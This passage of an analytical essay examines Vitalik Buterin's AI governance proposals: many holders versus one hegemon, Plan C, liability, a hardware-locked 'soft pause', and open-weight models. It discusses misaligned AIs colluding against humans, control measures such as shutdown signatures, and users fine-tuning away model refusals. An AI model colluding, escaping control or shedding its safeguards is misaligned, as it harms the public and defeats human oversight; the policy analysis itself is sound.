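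Part of this reasoning also counts against Buterin's preference for many centres of power. He says that wherever there is any competition, civilizations in which humans play a minor role will outperform those in which humans insist on control. Several rival superintelligences would create that competition, whereas a lone hegemon could end it. So spreading power may protect people from a bad ruler but still leave them dependent on machines. Buterin hopes to avoid that dependence mainly by merging human minds with AI.

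### The polls

In 2023, Buterin ran nine polls across three platforms. On each platform, he asked whether people would prefer a ten-year delay in AI to a monopoly held by a company, a government or a multinational body. Respondents preferred the delay in every case. The result surprised him and made him a little uneasy, because he thinks people underestimate how much would be lost in a decade of delay.

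Apart from the bias of polling Buterin's followers, the question's wording favoured delay because it left out who would enforce it. A ten-year delay covering every lab and government needs someone to inspect them and punish violations, so respondents who voted against a monopolist may have voted for an enforcer without noticing. Still, the polls suggest that adding more countries to the group that holds superintelligence doesn't by itself win people over, at least among Buterin's followers.

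### How one group pulls ahead

Buterin's *Balance of Power*, published in December 2025, explains more generally why he fears concentrated power. He wants what large companies, governments and popular movements can achieve, but he doesn't want any of them to dominate. For most of history, large organisations were held back because they were hard to coordinate and their knowledge leaked to competitors. He argues that automation is making coordination easier, while proprietary technology reduces the leaks because customers can use a product without being able to study or change it. If an organisation with twice the resources then makes more than twice the progress, its lead grows every year.

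A hegemon could therefore emerge without anyone having planned it. To prevent this, Buterin wants to spread technology deliberately, sometimes against its owners' wishes. According to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, he praises Sci-Hub, a website that distributes paywalled scientific papers without the publishers' permission, as an example of "mandatory diffusion". He also proposes a levy modelled on the European Union's carbon border charge. Companies would pay more the more tightly they restricted their technology, and nothing if they made it open source.

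The levy would affect a lab's incentives well before the lab became too strong to tax. But only a government could collect it, and a government that could make the richest AI companies pay would itself be very powerful. Forced sharing would also give dangerous tools to everyone, including attackers, so it is much easier to defend for scientific papers than for the most capable AI models.

### What Alexander is defending

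Scott Alexander coined the term SURA in *Against SURA* (2026) for three demands that he rejects, which Mowshowitz reproduces. The first is that companies that take alignment seriously stop building, whether or not their rivals do. The second is that their worried employees quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their employer is better than its competitors. The third is that worried countries ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own, even if they expect China to carry on. Alexander complains that these demands come with no plan for what happens if the race continues.

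Alexander would prefer an agreed global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen. He thinks that in a large share of the futures where humanity survives, Plan A fails and Plan C works. Plan C needs companies with safety-minded employees to be in the lead. If the careful companies stop and the careful employees leave, the careless ones will continue the race. Mowshowitz considers the need for a fallback Alexander's best point, but disputes that SURA would ruin that fallback. He expects that reasonable versions of SURA, such as people quitting and explaining why, would probably help even Plan C, though he isn't sure.

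Buterin answers with a principle he says he learned from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, which is to judge a way of treating people by what the world would be like if everyone did the same. One of those essays distinguishes symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anyone, from asymmetric ones, which work better for whoever is right. Honest debate is asymmetric, unlike a punch, because under good conditions the side with the truth has better evidence to offer. Buterin calls Plan C the opposite of these ideals. A data centre, for example, is symmetric because it trains a model just as fast for a reckless lab as for a conscientious one.

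He also thinks many conflicts have no villain. His example is the Bitcoin block size war, a dispute over how much transaction data the network should process at once. Both camps believed they were saving Bitcoin. If most conflicts are like that, people who crush their opponents because they are sure they are right will often destroy something of equal worth. Buterin believes that AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one, and that this shift explains both Plan C and the cruder talk of American dominance. He holds all of these views with only medium confidence.

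Buterin's claim that the two plans are effectively the same is more convincing about how they begin than about how they end. Both begin with people who accelerate because they trust their own side. But in Buterin's summary of Plan C, the labs pause among themselves and then release a safe AI just before others catch up. None of those steps gives the labs authority over anyone else, whereas under US-enforced nonproliferation a government goes on to stop latecomers. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) also includes a push for a worldwide halt in its description of Plan C, which would make the plans more alike. Even without a halt, the released AI would soon face less careful AIs, and if it could reliably hold them all off, it would be close to a hegemon itself.

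### If everyone who trusted themselves did the same

According to EconoTimes, Buterin says that when several groups adopt Plan C, each calls itself the safe one and so starts to see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. The groups become more secretive to protect their leads, and they trust fewer people. A plan meant to protect the world from reckless racers therefore produces a race among labs that all believe they are being responsible.

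However, a policy that would be disastrous if everyone followed it might still be good when followed by a lab that really is safer than the rest. If a lab with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe takes the lead from one with a 40% chance, the world is better off. Buterin's principle can't rule out this case, because it is about what happens when everyone acts on their confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified.

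The safer lab may keep a worse one from winning, but its entry can also speed up the race. If everyone then has less time for safety work, both percentages rise. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which lab is the 20% one, since all of them would claim to be, and rivals will react to the claim much as they would if it were false. So Buterin's argument does not prove that a careful lab should drop out, but it does put the burden on the lab to show that it is safer, with evidence others can check.

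Alexander replied to Buterin within days, and *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the part of his reply about surrender. Alexander repeats that he wants a mutual pause or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but he sees no reason why the better side should then give up. He thinks war is evil, yet would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its arms makers to stop supplying it. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but thinks no country should scrap its own while its enemies keep theirs.

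Pace instead imagines Mexican drug cartels arming to overthrow the government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. This comparison fits AI better than the Ukraine one in one respect, because a careful lab's failed superintelligence could kill people who had no part in the race, while Ukraine's artillery doesn't endanger uninvolved countries such as Brazil. But Pace's scenario includes a government strong enough to arrest both militias, and Alexander is asking what to do when nobody has that power.

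Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes an option between surrendering and racing, in which a lab stops work on new capabilities, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. The lab would lose some of its lead, but it would not leave the field to its rivals. Irving also doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run by at least six weeks is a mild, temporary version of pausing first. Alexander's Ukraine comparison is a weak argument against a pause that ends if it doesn't work.

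### Promises to foreigners

Buterin also objects that even a well-meaning winner might share its wealth too narrowly. Leading labs have said they want to share the wealth AI creates, but *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his concern that such programmes could mainly benefit citizens of the lab's own country. Most people elsewhere would have no legally binding claim to a share. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the lab were American, this would leave out nearly everyone.

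A treaty could give foreigners a claim, but no court could enforce it against a hegemon. This problem is worse for US-enforced nonproliferation than for Plan C, because US-enforced nonproliferation asks other countries to accept limits in return for that claim. Once those countries had fallen far enough behind, they could not make the winner keep honoring the treaty. Americans would at least still have a vote, if the winner continued to hold elections.

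### One holder or three?

None of this shows that several holders would be safer than one. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of superintelligence has a 70% chance of being good, meaning both aligned and benign. With three independent holders, there is a 34.3% chance that all are good, a 2.7% chance that none is, and a 63% chance that the group is mixed. Whether three holders are safer than one therefore depends on who prevails in a mixed group.

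If each holder independently has a 70% chance of being good, three holders have a 34.3% chance of all being good and a 63% chance of being mixed. Three holders are then safer than one only if the good ones prevail in more than about 57% of the mixed cases. Whether they would depends largely on the offence-defence balance.

| Assumption | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| One holder | 70% |
| Three independent holders, and one bad one can ruin everything | 34.3% |
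| Three independent holders, and the majority prevails | 78.4% |
| Three independent holders, and one good one can protect everyone | 97.3% |
| Three holders that are either all good or all bad | 70% |

Adding holders of superintelligence halves the chance of a good outcome if attack is easy enough, but nearly removes the danger if defence is easy enough. Buterin's case for plurality therefore depends on his case for defence, and someone who is not convinced by the filters and secure software has little reason to want three superintelligences.

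In the LessWrong discussion of Buterin's 2025 essay, Abram Demski objected to the assumption that the three AIs are independent. Labs train their AIs in similar ways, so the AIs may well share flaws. In the extreme case, all three are good or all three are bad, and plurality gains nothing. Partial similarity shrinks the benefit. If the three are equally likely to share one outcome or to be independent, the 78.4% in the table falls to 74.2%. Three labs might all make the same technical mistake, but their owners are unlikely to all become tyrants at once, so plurality protects better against bad people than against a shared alignment failure.

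Lukas Finnveden suggested that misaligned AIs might collude. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs strike such a bargain and jointly design Consensus-1. In the illustration, 18.9% of all cases have two bad holders and one good one. If the bad pair always cooperated and won, the good holders would have to prevail in about 81% of the cases with two good holders and one bad one, instead of 57% of all mixed cases.

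Tom Davidson replied that a misaligned AI might side with humans instead, particularly if it was the weaker partner and expected the stronger AI to betray it after they had won. Humans would need to offer it something it wanted and persuade it that they would keep their word. Siding with humans would also have to look more promising than siding with the other AI, which becomes less likely as the AIs gain strength. Davidson's point makes collusion less certain, but it would be risky to rely on an AI siding with humans.

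Kokotajlo has doubts about defence, but he doesn't want a lone hegemon either. He favours international control of the most dangerous AI, so he and Buterin differ mainly over how much the world can rely on defence and how much it must restrict AI.

### A test of Washington

The US government has already given one indication of how it would use power over advanced AI. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to leading models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result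 as licensing in practice.

Supporters of American enforcement may be somewhat encouraged that the government was able to stop two frontier models and that the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. But a foreign government deciding whether to accept permanent limits on its own AI would notice how little the word "voluntary" had meant for an American company. In June that company could still turn to the courts, Congress and the press, and Washington still had to consider foreign rivals, who could no longer object after an American victory.

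## How would dangerous AI be limited without a single enforcer?

Buterin's 2023 essay asked people not to build the riskiest kinds of superintelligence but gave no specific way to slow dangerous AI. He admitted this in January 2025 and considered what he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away. He chose legal liability. If he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would also support a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years.

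Two worries about regulation shaped both ideas. Laws tend to fit the technology of the day. For example, SB-1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and then the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their own armies and military contractors from safety rules, although Buterin thinks armies are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe.

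### Who pays for the damage?

Liability lets people sue whoever caused them legally recognised damage. Buterin thinks it makes the most sense to hold users liable, because they decide what an AI does. Users who might have to pay will prefer an AI that keeps responding to what they want, so developers would have a reason to build what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind" instead of systems that act on their own. He also expects user liability to have fewer side effects than rules aimed at developers, who might protect themselves by closing their code, checking every customer's identity or shutting out whole regions.

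Some users are anonymous, though, and most could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Buterin would therefore also consider liability for deployers, the companies that offer an AI as a service, and for the developers who build it. Both have money and affect how safe the product is. Neither can supervise how strangers use a model they have downloaded, but he thinks this problem is manageable because the strongest models will probably be closed.

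He also suggests holding the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI broke into a laboratory's machines and made a virus with them, the laboratory would have to pay part of the damages. This fits d/acc well because it gives owners a financial reason to secure their equipment beforehand. It could also be very unfair. A hospital might have to pay for a flaw in a software library that it did not write and had no staff to check.

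Liability is a weak deterrent against the worst disasters because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the lab's expected loss is at most $5 billion, or 0.5% of that. Buterin also concedes that lawsuits won't restrain militaries.

### How the soft pause would work

The simplest version would require owners to register industrial AI hardware and prove where it is, so that governments could order a shutdown. Buterin prefers a version that relies less on orders, in which manufacturers would build a tamper-resistant chip into every industrial AI machine, but not into laptops or phones. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, would each publish a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone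 can check. The machines would need all three signatures to keep running, so if one body withheld its signature, they would stop when the previous week's signatures expired.

The same signatures would unlock every device, so the signers could not stop a university's machine while letting an army's run. They might still try to pass signatures secretly to a favoured army during a pause. To prevent this, the chips could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had been published on a blockchain, a public ledger like Ethereum's, where everyone else could use them.

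Buterin leaves out consumer devices because he does not want spy chips in people's laptops, which is also why he aims for a 90–99% cut and not a complete stop. He thinks a cut of that size could still decide a fast-moving fight between humans and a runaway AI. But because the schedule is weekly, a refusal could take up to seven days to take effect, which is slow if the AI needs only hours.

The delay would also be limited. If researchers found ways to do the same work with a tenth of the computing power each year, a 90% cut in computing power would set AI back by about one year and a 99% cut by about two, or somewhat longer because the research itself needs computers. Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, since he expects that within five years a laptop will be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. He thinks the delay is still worthwhile because a year of "wartime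 mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

In July 2025 Buterin framed the same idea as a treaty regulating the most advanced hardware. The technology that makes hardware secure would also help inspectors verify the treaty. He expected military-linked groups to push hard for an exemption and insisted that they not get one, because progress confined to the military might be more dangerous than progress in the open. Using the same signature for every machine only partly solves this problem. An army could order machines built without the lock, and detecting them would require inspectors inside classified data centres.

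### What the extra time is for

Buterin wants to spend the extra time on defences that protect people whoever the attacker is, including secure software, cleaner air and loyal AI advisers. Kokotajlo had answered that societies also have to catch murderers. He thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned, and that misaligned AIs might be tolerable if they were weaker.

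The soft pause doesn't quite fit either approach. It protects nobody directly, but nobody has to identify the dangerous AI, because everyone's large machines stop. That would include defenders' machines, such as those searching for software flaws or designing vaccines. Defences already on people's own devices would keep working, which is another reason to build them before an emergency.

### Keeping capable AI in many hands

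In July 2025 Buterin argued that hostility to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, becomes riskier if one actor's lead is itself a danger. Kokotajlo agreed. Buterin also supported Public AI, an initiative to provide AI as public infrastructure, so that the people who run essential services could use new capabilities quickly. But he did not think openness alone made it good to speed up the most advanced AI. Helping others catch up without also speeding up the leaders is hard in practice, since a lab that publishes a better training method gives it to both.

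In November 2026 Buterin sympathized with open-weight labs in China and elsewhere, and said he had trouble taking the label "distillation attackers" seriously. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to EconoTimes, he opposes judging all these labs under one label and thinks their models could reduce the closed labs' advantage and give more people defensive tools.

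According to Lawfare, in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China's Moonshot AI of building a platform for large-scale covert distillation of American models, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible. The White House had already issued a memorandum that spring aimed at curbing distillation, and both houses of Congress were advancing bills on it, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

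Part of the dispute over distillation is about what to call it. Fudan University treats distillation as a widely accepted technique that Americans have relabelled as theft. *The distillation panic* also rejects the term "distillation attacks", because universities and businesses need the technique too, but it acknowledges that some Chinese labs hack or trick their way past the limits on American models. Buterin can reasonably defend distillation without defending the hacking and trickery. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, thinks distillation is nearly impossible to stop because it consists of asking a model questions. Thompson would bar American companies from forbidding it in their terms of service.

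Labs that depend on distillation can follow the leaders but will have trouble overtaking them, and the leaders could cut them off at the critical moment by keeping their best model private. Distillation may therefore narrow the gap in ordinary times but fail to do so in the emergency Buterin worries about most.

### Safeguards that users can remove

A closed lab can watch how people use its model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once a lab has released a model's weights, it can do neither. Users can also train the model a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, a step Buterin himself calls only a speed bump. Mowshowitz makes this objection in a heading in *AI #176 Part 2*, "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".

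As a partial remedy, a lab could leave material about cyberattacks out of a model's training data instead of only teaching the model to refuse. If the previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and the new one would score 90% without this step and 80% with it, leaving the material out would undo only a sixth of the improvement.

Restoring knowledge that a model lacks is probably harder than removing its refusals, but someone with enough material on cyberattacks could teach it to the model again. The remedy also has a drawback for d/acc, because Buterin wants developers to have good open tools for finding flaws in their own code, and a model that is worse at breaking into software will often be worse at finding those flaws. A lab could limit its own model this way without an enforcer, but other labs would not have to do the same.

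Anthropic's proposed alternative is mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic denies that this is a ban on open weights, but Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, thinks it amounts to one. Whether it does depends largely on the test. If testers assume that users will remove the safeguards, any open model with dangerous skills fails, while a closed model with the same skills can pass because its developer monitors the users. According to a report published on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin had earlier responded to Anthropic's criticism of open competitors by asking why Anthropic should decide which safeguards are suitable. An international tester would address that objection, but it would be another body with power over everyone's AI.

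Although Alexander supports Plan C, he calls himself neutral on open models in *Open Questions On Open Weights* and sees no need to spend political effort on a ban now. He expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give aligned closed models time to warn people and prepare for a dangerous open model. Buterin wants that gap to be small so that nobody can dominate. If it disappeared, Buterin's plan would have more of the balance it needs, but Alexander would lose his main reason for tolerating open models.

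Buterin's latest essay also suggests safety measures for people who are more worried about superintelligence and more opposed to open weights than he is. One, which EconoTimes calls a "transparent sandbox", is to split a model's weights physically between jurisdictions so that no organisation can easily control all of them. If each of three countries held a third of the model's layers, none could run it alone, and any of them could stop it by disconnecting. The model would be slow, because generating each word fragment would require sending data through all three countries. If each leg took a tenth of a second, a conversation would produce about three fragments a second. The arrangement might be acceptable for a few very dangerous models, but it can't limit models whose weights are already public.

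### Three keys and three vetoes

The soft pause concentrates a great deal of power in its signers, each of which could halt nearly all the world's large-scale AI by withholding its signature. A signer's power would be narrower than a hegemon's, because it could not use the machines or choose whom to stop, but it could threaten a halt to get something it wanted. That threat would become more powerful as hospitals, banks and armies relied more on AI.

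A shutdown could also happen by accident. If each body failed to publish on time in one week out of a thousand, the chance of at least one unplanned shutdown in a year would be about 14%. Requiring any two signatures instead of all three would cut this to about 0.02%, but two bodies could then keep a dangerous AI running over the third's objection. Buterin's version accepts more accidental shutdowns so that a single worried signer can stop everything.

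Kokotajlo also wants international control, and compares it to the UN Security Council, which he considers a hegemon only in a harmless sense. Noah Weinberger, a politics student in the same discussion, replied that the five permanent members can each veto any measure that threatens them or their allies, so a treaty with real force is unlikely to emerge there. Under Buterin's soft pause, a veto by one of the signers would cause the shutdown instead of blocking action. That would not help create the scheme, though, because the same governments would have to agree to install the locks.

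The signatures must also remain impossible to forge for as long as the chips last. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the US government and eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. A lock with an outdated signature method would let a forger keep machines running through a pause. Manufacturers could make the method replaceable, but whoever controlled the updates would then have another way to control the lock.

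### Who would make a holdout comply?

Current chip technology covers only part of what Buterin needs, which includes a lock that an unwilling government can't remove from a machine in its own building. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, proposed location checks for exported AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced optional software that lets customers track their chips' location, which is far short of such a lock. Nvidia opposes remote shutdown, and argued in an August 2025 post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a remote shutdown switch would help hackers.

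Even with a working lock, a pause could not cut computing power deeply until old chips without the lock made up a small share of the total. Suppose every new AI chip had the lock from tomorrow, the world's stock of computing power tripled each year, and nobody retired old chips. A pause could then cut available computing power by 90% after about 2.1 years and by 99% after about 4.2. If superintelligence is five years away, waiting for the 99% cut would take most of that time.

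A country that makes its own chips could stay out. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that most Chinese models are designed for Nvidia hardware, but that Chinese companies are developing alternatives and have already trained some models on them. A pause could meet its target of cutting the world's computing power by 90–99% and still give such a country the lead. If a holdout had 5% of that power, the pause could cut the total by 95%, but the holdout would then have nearly all the large AI machines still running.

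Buterin's January 2025 essay sets no penalty for countries that refuse to take part. Members of a treaty could refuse to sell chips and chipmaking machines to outsiders, which would work while a few countries control the supply. A coalition that included both the United States and China could do this to a small holdout without either becoming a hegemon. If the holdout were the United States or China, only the other could apply serious pressure, and the result might be the sabotage and strikes on data centres that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

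The two countries could also enforce the bargain by reciprocity, each stopping only as long as the other did. Each would need to detect cheating before it brought a decisive advantage. Alexander's preferred Plan A is meant to make this possible by letting both countries know where all the chips are. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he defends the tracking against critics who call it a "global panopticon". He and Buterin both want a check that does not depend on trusting the other side.

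So the soft pause still needs coercion, but it can avoid a single enforcer if Washington and Beijing both want the pause and monitor each other. They can then press smaller holdouts together while obeying the same rule. If either refuses, the pause is abandoned or the other tries to impose it, which would be close to the plan Buterin rejects. Even a successful pause wouldn't stop people from running models they had already downloaded on ordinary computers, so it would have to begin before anyone released a model that was dangerous on such hardware.

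The table compares the soft pause with US-enforced nonproliferation in Aschenbrenner's version.

| | Soft pause | US-enforced nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Three international bodies, any of which can stop the machines | The United States and its allies |
| Who is bound | Everyone with industrial AI hardware, including armies | Everyone outside the winning coalition |
| What is checked | Whether the hardware contains a working lock | Other countries' AI chips and projects |
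| What happens to violators | Locked machines stop automatically; there is no stated penalty for using unlocked ones | They lose the promised benefits and face a coalition with superior weapons |
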